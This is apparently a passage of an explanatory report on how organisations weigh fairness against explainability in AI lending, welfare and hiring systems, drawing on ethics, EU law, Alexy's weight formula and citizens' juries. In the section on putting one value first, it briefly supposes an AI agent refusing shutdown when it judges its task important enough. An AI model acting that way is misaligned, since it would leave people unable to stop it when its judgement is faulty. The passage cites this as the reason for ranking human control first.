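These questions are useful, and the fourth suggests an option the bank might have missed. Since the complex model changes nothing for applicants with longer histories, the bank could keep the scorecard for them and still get the whole gain in fairness. But then only the applicants it wants to help would lose their explanations, which would make the sixth condition harder to meet.

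Tomlinson argues in *Balancing Principles in Beauchamp and Childress* that such conditions cannot settle a real conflict. The first begs the question because it requires a stronger reason for one value, which balancing was supposed to supply. The others identify cases in which a different action would infringe the values less. For example, Beauchamp and Childress reject compulsory HIV tests before marriage because such tests find few cases that voluntary ones would miss, and because counselling protects spouses better. That is a good argument, but it doesn't settle what to do if only compulsory tests worked.

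Tomlinson finds that when a conflict is real, Beauchamp and Childress simply state a verdict. In one of their cases, a doctor tells a patient about a positive HIV test against the patient's wishes, to protect the patient's sexual partners. Beauchamp and Childress consider this justified "in light of the possible consequences" and offer no further reason why the partners' safety outweighs the patient's autonomy. Many readers will agree, but they give readers who disagree no argument for reconsidering.

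*Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* raises the same problem for developers, who may satisfy all six conditions and still choose differently. Suppose that the bank has 10,000 creditworthy applicants, of whom 1,000 have short histories. Suppose also that a quarter of the people it wrongly refuses can use an explanation to correct a mistake and get the loan, and that nobody can do this without one:

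| Creditworthy people without a loan | Scorecard | Complex model |
|---|---|---|
| Short histories, at first | 300 | 150 |
| Others, at first | 900 | 900 |
| Short histories, after corrections | 225 | 150 |
| Others, after corrections | 675 | 900 |
| Total, after corrections | 900 | 1,050 |

A developer who wants the fewest wrongful refusals in total would keep the scorecard. One who wants to protect the worst-off group would choose the complex model, because it leaves 15 per cent of creditworthy applicants with short histories without a loan, compared with 22.5 per cent under the scorecard. The two developers agree on every fact in the table, and the six conditions do not favour either choice.

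### When a government withholds its criteria

Courts use a more structured form of balancing called the proportionality test. A court asks whether a restriction of a right has a legitimate aim, is suitable for achieving it, is necessary, and does no more harm than good. Warthon (2024) applies this test in *Restricting access to AI decision-making in the public interest* to governments that refuse to explain an automated decision because people might use the explanation to game the system.

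The right to this explanation comes from Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people subject to a fully automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Under Article 23, legislators can restrict this right for important public interests, such as social security, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. Suppose the benefits office's model automatically suspends payments when it flags an application, and a law lets the office keep all its criteria secret.

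Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, but saving money is a weaker one. Warthon cites guidance from European data protection authorities that a burden on public budgets is not enough to justify a restriction. An office may also want secrecy because its system is badly designed, so Warthon argues that the office should have to show it has dealt with possible flaws.

To be suitable, secrecy has to make cheating harder. It may do so for the warning sign about declared income, because a dishonest applicant can easily declare a little less. Secrecy does nothing for a criterion such as age, which applicants cannot change and the office can look up. DUO's rule, for example, gave higher risk scores to younger students, who could not have lowered their scores by knowing this. The office therefore needs a reason for each criterion it withholds, and a law that covers all of them goes too far.

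Necessity means no milder measure would work as well. The office could explain the criteria that applicants cannot manipulate, or let a trusted intermediary check the system. It could also compare declared incomes with tax records. If applicants could no longer gain by declaring a little less, the office could publish that sign with little harm.

In the last stage, the court weighs what secrecy achieves against the harm it does. Suppose that hiding the income sign prevents 40 fraudulent claims a year, but 600 innocent people have their payments suspended without learning why. Warthon, drawing on EU case law, suggests considering how serious the restriction is, how sensitive the data are, and whether people have another remedy. Secrecy would be hard to defend if the 600 waited months for their money, and easier if a caseworker heard each of them within two days. Judges could still disagree,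 because there is no common measure for comparing a prevented fraud with an unexplained suspension.

The government also has to prove its case. The Dutch government withheld the risk model and indicators of SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, to keep people from adjusting their behaviour. In 2020 a Dutch court found that the government had not provided enough information for people to assess whether objective facts justified treating them as a higher risk. Warthon notes that an agency may be unable to provide this information because only its supplier knows how the system works. A contract can require the supplier to help, but public buyers often have little bargaining power, so Warthon would put the duty on suppliers directly.

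Some legal scholars object that the last stage puts fundamental rights on the same level as any other public interest. Defenders answer that courts start with a presumption in favour of the right. Courts can also often avoid the problem. Petersen's *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* describes how Canada's Supreme Court has effectively relied on the first three stages, especially the search for a less restrictive measure. That search needs no exchange rate between values, because all the measures compared achieve the aim equally well. Rejecting the more restrictive measure is much like dropping a dominated option.

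### Explanations and trade secrets

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case about a private company that wanted to keep its method secret. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment firm, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. The firm told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. It argued that trade secrets protected the rest.

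The Court held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. But the Austrian court could find it enough for the firm to tell her how far the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

This is a specification of explainability, and it narrows the bank's conflict. Nobody has to understand the complex model to run it again with a different income. The bank could tell an applicant that an extra €200 a month would have led to an approval, and she could check whether the bank had recorded her income correctly. That may not always be enough, because the bank still could not say why the model set the threshold there. If the refusal was based on many small patterns in her bank account, there might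 be no single change worth reporting. Still, the bank should test this kind of explanation before concluding that it cannot explain the complex model's decisions.

The Court also ruled that a company cannot decide on its own to withhold trade secrets or other people's data. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which balances the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would reveal a trade secret. The Court rejected that rule because EU law requires the interests to be balanced case by case, so a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

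The judgment applies only by analogy to a government that keeps its criteria secret to prevent gaming, because it did not concern that reason for secrecy. But a similar procedure could work. The benefits office could show its criteria to a judge, who would test whether disclosing them would help people cheat. The applicant would have to trust the judge's conclusion without seeing the evidence, which is worse than seeing it but better than having to trust the office.

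The applicant's legal right to an explanation applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. If a caseworker seriously considers every flag, the decision may fall outside this category, so adding human oversight could remove that right. Token review is less likely to remove it. Warthon describes an earlier judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the Court treated a credit score as the decision because a low score often led lenders to refuse a loan.

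### Alexy's weight formula

In *On Balancing and Subsumption*, the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy (2003) argues that balancing can be rational. He is replying to Jürgen Habermas, who had written that courts weigh values "arbitrarily or unreflectively". Alexy's central rule is that the more a decision harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. Judges can grade both the harm and the importance as light, moderate or serious, and give reasons for each grade.

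In one of Alexy's examples, the satirical magazine *Titanic* called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks, which Germany's Constitutional Court considered a serious interference with free expression. The first phrase belonged to a series of joke descriptions and harmed the officer moderately at most, so it did not justify damages. The word "cripple" was humiliating and harmed him seriously, so the Court accepted damages for it. A reader who disagrees can identify which of these judgments of seriousness to dispute.

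Alexy also put this reasoning into a formula, which Petersen (2020), in *Alexy and the "German" Model of Proportionality*, sets out and criticises:

weight of principle 1 relative to principle 2 = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

I is how seriously the decision affects the principle. W is the principle's abstract weight, meaning its importance apart from the case, and R is the reliability of the evidence. Alexy assigns 1 to light, 2 to moderate and 4 to serious. Principle 1 prevails if the result is above 1, and principle 2 if it is below 1.

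Suppose the bank considers the loss of explanations serious (4), gives explainability a moderate abstract weight (2), and is certain that the loss would occur (1). The result is 4 × 2 × 1 = 8. It considers the gain in fairness moderate (2) and gives fairness a high abstract weight (4). But the evidence comes from a single test on old applications, so the bank sets its reliability at ½, and the result is 2 × 4 × ½ = 4. Since 8/4 = 2, the bank keeps the scorecard. If a larger trial then made the evidence certain, fairness would also score 8, and the two values would tie.

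*Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* explains that constitutional lawyers consider an interference with a right disproportionate only if it outweighs the reasons for it, so in a tie the interference is allowed. By this convention, the bank could adopt the complex model. But the convention leaves room for the choices of an elected parliament, and it's not obvious that a bank should have the same leeway.

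Petersen's main objection is that grades such as light, moderate and serious give only an order. They do not show that a serious harm is four times as bad as a light one, so multiplying them makes no sense. Petersen calls the choice of 1, 2 and 4 arbitrary and suggests that 1, 10 and 15 would be just as defensible. In the bank's example this change makes no difference, because each side has one serious and one moderate grade. It matters if the bank compares serious harm to a value of light abstract weight with moderate harm to a value of moderate weight:

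| Light, moderate, serious | Serious harm, light value | Moderate harm, moderate value | Which prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 | Neither |
| 1, 10, 15 | 15 × 1 = 15 | 10 × 10 = 100 | The moderate value |
| 1, 2, 9 | 9 × 1 = 9 | 2 × 2 = 4 | The light value |

Even with a perfect scale, the numbers would mostly reflect a judgement that somebody had already made. If a manager thinks that losing explanations is only a moderate harm, they write 2 instead of 4, and the result changes from a clear win to a tie. Multiplying the scores adds nothing to the bank's reasonable argument that the two sides are evenly matched but the evidence for the fairness gain is weaker.

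The formula can still help people find out where they disagree. If two managers give the same grades for everything except the loss of explanations, they can stop arguing about fairness in general and look at how many refused applicants use their explanations. The R term is also a useful reminder that a large gain should count for less when the evidence for it is weak.

Petersen also discusses attempts to avoid the problem of a common scale. The US judge Antonin Scalia compared balancing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. The German scholar Christoph Engel proposes comparing proportions instead, so that adding 20 per cent to the line would justify taking 10 per cent off the rock. The complex model would halve wrongful refusals among people with short histories, which is 50 per cent of the greatest possible improvement. If it removed every explanation, the loss would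 be 100 per cent, and the bank would keep the scorecard. Petersen objects that this method assumes full fairness and full explainability are worth the same, which is what the bank was trying to decide.

### Adding up scores

The employer's three remaining systems for ranking applicants, A, B and C, have scores for fairness and explainability of (0.9, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.9). A common way to choose among them is a weighted sum. The employer multiplies each score by a weight, with weights that add up to 1, and picks the system with the highest total. If w is the weight on fairness, the totals are:

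- A: 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.7w
- B: 0.5w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5
- C: 0.2w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.7w

With equal weights, A and C both score 0.55. Shifting the weights in either direction raises one of those scores, so B, at 0.5, never ranks first. An employer who uses a weighted sum therefore rules out the compromise whatever weights it chooses.

One argument for this result is that an employer using A for half its vacancies and C for the other half would average 0.55 on both values, which is better than B. But an applicant whom A rejects still gets an explainability of 0.2, and gains little from applicants for other jobs getting 0.9. The average is a good guide only if the employer cares more about its hiring as a whole than about what each applicant receives. Small errors in the scores could also change the result. If B scored 0.6 on both values, it would win for any weight on fairness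 between about 0.43 and 0.57.

Other rules give different winners:

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.45 on fairness | 0.515 | 0.500 | 0.585 | C |
| Same weights, explainability scores halved | 0.460 | 0.363 | 0.338 | A |
| Lowest of the two scores | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | B |
| Product of the two scores | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.18 | B |

The first two rows describe the same systems and use the same weights, but C's lead disappeared when explainability was measured from 0 to 0.5 instead of from 0 to 1. A weight on its own therefore means very little. Managers should ask how much fairness they would want in return for a given loss of explainability, rather than decide that fairness is "45 per cent of what matters". On the original scale, a weight of 0.45 implies that a loss of 0.1 in explainability requires a gain of about 0.12 in fairness. Managers can discuss whether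 that is right if they know what 0.1 means for applicants.

The rule that picks the option with the highest minimum score protects whichever value does worst, and it selects B. But its choice also depends on how the scores are scaled. If the employer divided the explainability scores by four, B's lowest score would be 0.125 and C's would be 0.2, so the rule would select C.

Multiplying the scores avoids this problem, because dividing one set of scores by four divides every product by four and leaves the order unchanged. Petersen describes a version that Paul-Erik Veel adapted from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining, which multiplies the gains above a minimum for each value. The result depends on the minimums, both of which are zero in the table. If the employer required at least 0.3 for explainability and kept the fairness minimum at zero, A would drop out, B would score 0.5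 × 0.2 = 0.10 and C would score 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so C would win.

In *Tipping the Scales*, Araszkiewicz, Zurek and colleagues (2025) build their model around such minimums. Their example is Kraków, which banned coal and wood heating because of severe smog, although many residents owned coal-burning heaters. Each legal principle has a minimum level that a decision should respect, and the model then looks for the best balance among the options. With a minimum of 0.3 on each value, only B would remain and the employer would have nothing left to balance. Araszkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that legal principles contain no such numbers, and suggest asking expert lawyers or inferring them from past judgments. An employer would have to set its own minimums, but it could at least commit to "no system below 0.3" before knowing which supplier would benefit.

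Asking people for their weights may not help much either. *The four principles* used the analytic hierarchy process, which derives weights from pairwise comparisons, to measure how much importance people gave to principles of medical ethics. Participants gave avoiding harm about twice the weight of any other principle, but these weights did not predict what the same people chose in specific scenarios. According to the study, the scenarios may not have set the principles against each other clearly enough. Even so, if an employer surveys its managers about fairness in general, their answers may not match their views on A, B and C.

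### Putting one value first

A fixed ranking avoids weights. The highest-ranked value decides, and lower ones matter only if there is a tie. Furlan cites philosophers who ranked autonomy above doing good, or avoiding harm above other duties. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal covered in September 2026, ranks human control above its models' capability, autonomy and completion of tasks. The models must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training.

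A ranking makes sense here because it limits the system that would otherwise do the weighing. If an agent could refuse to stop whenever it considered its task important enough, people could not stop it when its judgement was faulty. A needless shutdown usually just leaves a task unfinished, while an agent that ignores a necessary shutdown could do much more damage.

The same ranking would be a poor guide for an employer choosing software. It does not rank fairness against explainability, so the employer could not use it to choose between A and C. If the employer put human control first in every respect, it would also have to let recruiters override any result, even if tests showed that their overrides made hiring less fair. The employer would do better to guarantee one narrow power, such as a recruiter's ability to stop the software at any time, and weigh the remaining questions.

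*Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* criticises approaches in which one value dominates, because an organisation can then skip the assessment of risks and benefits. The Austrian rule on trade secrets had that effect, since companies and officials did not have to find out what a customer needed to know or how much protection secrecy would really provide.

### Values without a common scale

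Some philosophers think weighing fails for a deeper reason. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin argued that people pursue many ends, that these can conflict, and that no single standard measures them all. On this view, fairness and explainability may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them against each other.

Some comparisons are still possible. Petersen distinguishes judging that one thing is better than another from judging that it is twice as good, and only the second judgement needs a common unit. The bank can see without an exchange rate that making its letters slightly clearer would not justify a thousand wrongful refusals. People often choose between incommensurable values, for instance when they take a less interesting job to live near their parents.

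In hard cases, neither option seems better. Ruth Chang, a philosopher who works on hard choices, argues that such options need not be equally good and may instead be "on a par". Suppose the bank's managers cannot say whether the scorecard or the complex model is better. The engineers then improve the complex model slightly, so that it wrongly refuses 14.5 instead of 15 per cent of creditworthy people with short histories. If the two models had been equally good, the improved one would now be better than the scorecard, but most of the managers would probably still be unable to decide. Alexy's formula cannot distinguish options that are equal from options that are on a par. With its three grades, the gain from the improved model would still count as moderate, so a tie at 8 would remain a tie in both cases. A scale fine enough to register the improvement would break the tie in both.

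Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz give a more precise description in *Degrees of Commensurability and the Repugnant Conclusion*. They consider all the orderings of the options that a person could reasonably hold. One option is better than another if every permissible ordering ranks it higher. B is better than the dominated system D in this sense, because nobody who cares about fairness and explainability could reasonably prefer D. If permissible orderings disagree about which of A and B ranks higher, neither is better. But B comes close to being better if nearly all of them rank it above A, and the employer then has more reason to choose it than if the orderings were evenly divided. The employer still has to decide which orderings are reasonable, and people who disagree about A and B may disagree about that too.

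These distinctions matter when software learns values from people's choices. A common method is to show people two options at a time, ask which they prefer, and give higher numbers to the options chosen more often. Suppose 100 of the bank's employees compare the scorecard with the complex model, and 50 choose each. The two models get equal numbers whether all 100 employees consider them equally good, all 100 consider them on a par and picked one because they had to, or 50 care strongly about explanations and 50 about wrongful refusals.

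The bank would need to respond differently in each case. If the employees considered the models equal, a small improvement to the complex model would win nearly all of them over. If they were firmly divided, it would win over almost nobody, and half the employees would object to whichever model the bank chose. More comparisons of the original kind would only measure the 50–50 split more precisely, so the bank should let people answer that neither option is better, and ask for their reasons. It could also repeat the comparison with a slightly improved model to see who changes sides.

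### When to stop weighing

Weighing can settle a choice if every reasonable set of weights leads to the same answer. Suppose the employer's managers understand the scales and disagree about the weight of fairness, but all put it between 0.6 and 0.8. In that range A scores at least 0.62 and C at most 0.48, so they can choose A without agreeing on an exact weight. If their weights run from 0.4 to 0.6, some managers favour A and others C. Compromising on 0.5 would not help, because A and C tie at that weight.

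At that point the employer should check whether more evidence could narrow the disagreement. Managers who favour C may believe that applicants will use the explanations to correct mistakes, and a trial could show how often they do. Past decisions about similar systems may also help. But if the managers accept the same facts and still disagree, somebody with the authority to choose should do so openly, because another round of scoring would only hide the choice in the weights, where the people affected are unlikely to find it.

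Much of the legal dispute about balancing is about who should do it. Petersen notes that even critics of balancing accept that somebody has to choose between, for example, an embryo's right to life and a woman's control over her own body. They want a parliament to make that choice, because voters can remove its members. Petersen finds this plausible up to a point, but warns that the political process can neglect minorities and favour well-organised lobbies, so courts need some way to check the result. Germany's Constitutional Court seems cautious in checking legislation, since Petersen finds that it usually relies on narrower grounds than Alexy's general balancing when it strikes down a law.

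Organisations that use AI have the same problem on a smaller scale. The bank's board has the legal authority to choose a lending model, but people with short credit histories did not elect the board and make up only a tenth of creditworthy applicants. An analyst who finds both models defensible should tell the board so, and report how many people each would harm and which assumptions would change the result. That report would not settle whether the board should make the choice alone.

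## Deciding by deliberation

The bank's board could ask a wider group to discuss the scorecard and the complex model instead of choosing between them on its own. One common format is the citizens' jury, in which a small group chosen to resemble the population hears evidence, deliberates and votes on a question. Another is a standing panel of people with a direct stake, such as welfare recipients who advise a benefits office.

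Deliberation can supply information that an analyst lacks. Someone with a short credit history may know that refusal letters tend to arrive too late to be useful, which no test of the model would reveal. Hearing other people's reasons can also change participants' views. A manager who regards explanations as a courtesy might think differently after hearing how an applicant used one to correct a wrong entry. If people still disagree, a vote can give the decision an authority that the board's own choice would lack, because the losing side had a fair chance to persuade the others.

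These benefits do not always occur together. If the managers disagree about values, discussion may leave them as divided as before, and the case for a jury then depends mostly on its authority. That authority is rather weak for a refused applicant who did not sit on the jury and had no say in choosing its members.

The bank would have to make several choices before the jury met, and each could affect the result. Asking "How should we explain the complex model?" instead of "Which model should we use?" assumes that the bank will adopt the complex model. A jury that mirrors the population would include few people with short credit histories. The choice of witnesses determines whether jurors hear from a refused applicant or only from lending staff. If the organisers leave out the scorecard with one or two extra factors, the jurors will face a harder trade-off than the bank does. The bank also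 needs a rule for turning votes into a decision, and it has to say beforehand whether it will follow the result, either follow it or publish its reasons for not doing so, or merely take note of it.

### Two juries on accuracy and explanations

In February 2019, two juries in England discussed whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate, a problem very like the bank's. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces UK data protection law, and a patient-safety research centre in Manchester commissioned the juries. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) describe the results in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. One jury met in Coventry and the other in Manchester. Each had 18 members, who received £500 for five days, and both followed the same programme with the same two facilitators.

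The jurors spent the first two days learning about AI and data protection law. They also heard one expert argue for performance and another for explanations, according to the Jefferson Center, the US organisation whose staff led the sessions. On the third and fourth days they discussed four uses of AI. For each use they voted anonymously for one of three imaginary systems:

- System A was less accurate than a human expert, but people could trace its reasoning from start to end.
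- System B was as accurate as a human expert. People could find out which factors mattered, but not how.
- System C was more accurate than a human expert and gave no explanation.

The last column below shows how many of the 36 jurors considered it very or fairly important for a person to receive an explanation:

| Use | System A | System B | System C | Explanation important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
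| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 (86%) | 10 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 (92%) | 13 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 (25%) | 24 |
| Offering offenders rehabilitation instead of a charge | 15 | 13 | 8 (22%) | 26 |

In the health cases, most jurors thought patients had little use for an explanation. One said that stroke patients don't usually ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. Another said of kidney matching, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". But a rejected job applicant could use an explanation to do better next time, and an offender could learn what to work on in rehabilitation. Jurors also cared less about accuracy in recruitment because they doubted there was a single best person for the job. They worried more about bias in hiring and criminal justice than in health, and thought explanations would help people find it.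 Some, however, saw AI as a way to correct human decision-makers' biases.

These reasons may be more useful to the bank than the percentages. They suggest that an explanation matters most when the recipient can act on it. A refused borrower can correct a wrong entry or pay off a debt, so the bank's case looks more like the recruitment case than the stroke case. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that rules on explanations should differ between fields, since always giving people a right to an explanation might go against what they want.

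### How much the votes show

The organisers chose accuracy levels that made the options clearly different, and did not try to match the performance of real systems. The votes therefore show what the jurors would prefer if the more accurate system could not provide explanations. An employer cannot tell from the votes whether that is true of the software on offer, and the comparisons of interpretable and opaque models suggest that the accuracy gap is often small. A bank that ran its own jury could avoid this problem by giving jurors the test results for its models.

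Thirty-six people are also a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random and had voted independently, the 42 per cent who chose System A in the criminal justice case would be consistent with support from anywhere between about 27 and 58 per cent of the public. The majorities in the health cases are large enough to remain majorities even with such a margin of error.

The two juries also disagreed about recruitment. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose System B, while in Manchester each system got six votes. If the two cities had the same mix of opinions and everyone voted independently, a gap this large in support for System B would occur less than one time in fifty. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because recruitment stood out among four cases. More importantly, jurors do not vote independently after several days of discussion. One persuasive juror could have moved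 several votes, and with only one jury in each city, that effect can't be separated from a real difference between Coventry and Manchester. Six juries of 12 would give better evidence of what the public thinks after deliberation than two juries of 36.

The Jefferson Center lists the recruitment method as random selection, but van der Veer and colleagues explain that people answered advertisements. The organisers then chose 36 of the 451 applicants to match the population in age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and earlier views on automation. They found 32 of the 36 through a job website, and job seekers may have unusual views on software that screens applicants. The witnesses also differed between cases. In the health cases, jurors heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and from someone who supports stroke patients. In the other cases, they heard from recruitment staff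 and criminal justice experts, who would use the system, but not from anyone it might reject. This could explain some of the difference between health and the other fields.

### Quick choices and the wording of accuracy

The jurors voted only after discussing each case, so their votes do not show what the discussion changed. *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (Hunsicker, König and Langer, 2025) offers a rough comparison. In this online experiment, 468 people chose between three similar systems, with accuracies of 75, 85 and 95 per cent, for use in medicine, hiring, credit scoring or criminal justice. Participants took about two minutes on average.

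Like the jurors, the online participants favoured accuracy more in medicine than elsewhere, but the difference was much smaller. The study's regression implies that roughly four in ten chose the most accurate system for medicine and three in ten for hiring or credit scoring. About nine in ten jurors chose the most accurate system in the health cases. Deliberation may have made the jurors keener on accuracy in medicine, but the cases also differed. The jurors' cases included stroke, which needs treatment within hours, while the online participants were choosing a system to predict an eye disease.

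Hunsicker and colleagues also tested whether wording matters. Half of the participants read that the systems were right in 75, 85 or 95 per cent of cases, and the other half read that they were wrong in 25, 15 or 5 per cent. The researchers expected the "error" wording to make people favour the most accurate system. The results were in that direction, but the difference was not significant. The "accuracy" wording reduced the odds of preferring a more accurate system by an estimated 19 per cent, but the data are compatible with anything from a 42 per cent reduction to a 14 per cent increase.

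The wording did affect how people felt about the system they had chosen. Those who read about accuracy rather than error considered it more competent and trusted it more, by a little under 0.2 points on a five-point scale, although the figures were equivalent. Hunsicker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people were more willing to accept advice from a system with "80 per cent accuracy" than from one with a "20 per cent error rate". Wording may therefore matter less when people choose a system than when they later decide whether to overrule it. Organisers should give both figures, which is easy to do, but on this evidence they should worry more about other kinds of framing.

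### What the organisers leave off the agenda

The question put to a jury can restrict its result far more than the wording of a percentage. In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) examine a jury they helped to run in Brussels on a hypothetical AI system that would distribute scarce electricity during a brownout. Because the jury was part of a research project on AI, the researchers told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should be used for this at all. One juror complained that there was "no debate about if AI is necessary".

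The evidence was narrow as well. A computer scientist and a legal scholar appeared as experts, but nobody from the city's energy-sharing groups did. When jurors asked what data the system would use and how it would decide, nobody could tell them, because the system did not exist. The jurors produced seven principles, including that the system must redistribute electricity in favour of disadvantaged people and that it must collect as little data as possible. These two can conflict, since the system needs data to find out who is disadvantaged. The jury was supposed to resolve such conflicts, but principles alone leave them unresolved. Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit that the list resembles those that experts write.

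Other panels have had similar limits. In the Dutch city of Amersfoort, officials consulted an ethics panel about an AI assistant that writes up conversations between neighbourhood teams and their clients. Klankbordgroep Digitale Ethiek's *Inzet AI-assistent voor gespreksverslaglegging wijkteams Amersfoort* (2025) records that the officials asked how to win residents' trust so that they would consent, what unwanted effects the panel foresaw, and what later evaluations should study. The panel could raise a fundamental objection as an unwanted effect, but the officials did not ask whether the city should use the assistant. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) considers this a general weakness of citizens' assemblies, which tend to treat the question they are given almost as if it were a mathematical problem.

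A better question can be simple. *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* describes an Australian jury that considered "under what circumstances, if any" health services should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. The words "if any" allow jurors to answer "none". *A Step Too Far?* describes two Australian juries on fully automated farms in 2025, whose organisers also left room for that answer. One jury, made up mostly of consumers, met in Melbourne, and the other met in a farming region.

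Open questions can be harder to interpret, though, and they tend to get broad answers. *Assessing the Quality of Community Jury Deliberations*, which compares an online jury with an in-person one, found that the in-person jurors debated what their first question meant and may have had less time to deliberate as a result. An earlier UK jury organised by the RSA, a British charity, wanted some level of human oversight for AI decisions, which leaves open who should oversee what and how much time they should have to do it. In Ireland, a jury on AI in health care called for strong legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025).

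EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) documents the assembly with the widest agenda, held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The members chose their own five issues and spent most of the first three days learning about the subject and narrowing it down. Their proposals included a federal office for AI and a label for work made by humans. These may be good ideas for a government, but they would not help the bank choose a model.

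| Panel | Members | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, 2019 | 36, in two juries | Choose one of three systems for each of four uses | Votes on each use |
| Ireland, 2024 | 24 | Make recommendations on AI in health care | 25 recommendations |
| Switzerland, 2025 | 40 | Choose issues and draft proposals | About 20 proposals |
| Brussels, published in 2026 | 20 selected, 9 at the last session | Set conditions for an electricity system | Seven principles |

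The English design seems the most useful of these for an operational decision, provided the organisers add "none of these" to the list of systems.

Whoever runs a panel also chooses most of the evidence. The EPFL AI Center organised the Swiss assembly and helped to fund it, and one of its professors gave the introductory lecture. The members later proposed lasting public funding for AI research at institutions such as EPFL, and on average they left with a more favourable view of AI. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so they apparently did not feel steered, but an outsider who disliked the proposals could still reasonably object to EPFL's role. The English juries were better protected against this objection because they had an oversight panel of three people with no stake in the outcome, who checked all the materials for bias.

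### Who has to be in the room

Even careful recruitment reaches only people who are willing to come. The Swiss organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people, of whom 734 completed a questionnaire and 177 volunteered for the four days. The volunteers were more educated than the other respondents and less often on the political right. The organisers could partly correct for this when they drew the final 40, but only for characteristics they had measured. Some of the Brussels jurors said they had come because they were already interested in AI. That could matter, because Hunsicker and colleagues found that people who enjoy engaging with technology were more likely to choose the transparent system, while people who readily trust technology preferred the accurate one. Attendance in Brussels also fell from 14 at the first session to 12 and then 9, so only the jurors who stayed to the end made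 the final decisions.

A representative jury can still leave out the people a decision affects most. Amsterdam had about 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024, or roughly one resident in 25. If the city drew juries of 18 at random, nearly half would include no recipients.

The other jurors might try to speak for welfare claimants, but research suggests that they would slightly misjudge claimants' views. In the first of three surveys reported in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025), 987 Americans rated who should handle a welfare application, from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). The AI was always one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected more people. Claimants were on average 5.9 points less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide. When non-claimants tried to answer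 as claimants would, they overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points.

In the second survey, with 1,462 people in the UK, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, even though they earned money for accurate guesses. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were not significantly wrong. The researchers found no sign that non-claimants guessed better if they knew a claimant or had once claimed another benefit. A right to appeal to a public servant did not significantly change people's preferences.

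These gaps are small on a scale of 100, but an average hides them. If claimants make up a fifth of a group and everyone's answer counts equally, the average lies 4.7 points from the claimants' view and only 1.2 points from everyone else's. In the third survey, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave about half as much weight to speed as non-claimants did and slightly less weight to accuracy, so a greater fear of mistakes does not fully explain their reluctance. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise, which is a good reason to ask claimants themselves.

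In the autumn of 2021, Amsterdam officials first presented Smart Check to the city's Participation Council, whose 15 members included benefit recipients and people who represented them. The council's comments led the city to use fewer characteristics and to leave out age, according to the Pulitzer Center. The council still objected after two further meetings, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should discontinue it. It also called the algorithm "disproportionate", since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved it, and the city went ahead.

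Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check and thought there was "too much emotion" in the group. That may be true, but the council's argument about the 3 per cent was sound, and the pilot did flag too many people. None of the bodies that approved the project consisted of people it might flag.

The council's rejection does not prove that Smart Check was worse than the alternative, selection by biased caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council, agreed that the existing system discriminated and said the council had always maintained this. Other residents also have a legitimate interest in how the city checks applications, since they pay for the benefits. An organisation can take account of both groups by reserving jury seats for the people most affected and publishing their votes separately. The people who make the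 final decision should know if the jury as a whole favours a system but most of the recipients on it do not.

### Consultation that cannot change the decision

*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) cites research that finds participation tokenistic when organisers consult communities after making the core decisions. The paper distinguishes supplying data or opinions from having standing, meaning the ability to influence, contest, revise, veto or appeal decisions about a system. By this test, the Participation Council had some standing over which characteristics the model used but none over whether the project continued. Open Research Amsterdam, a platform for research on the city, says the council "provided valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm". This is accurate but omits that the council had asked the city to stop.

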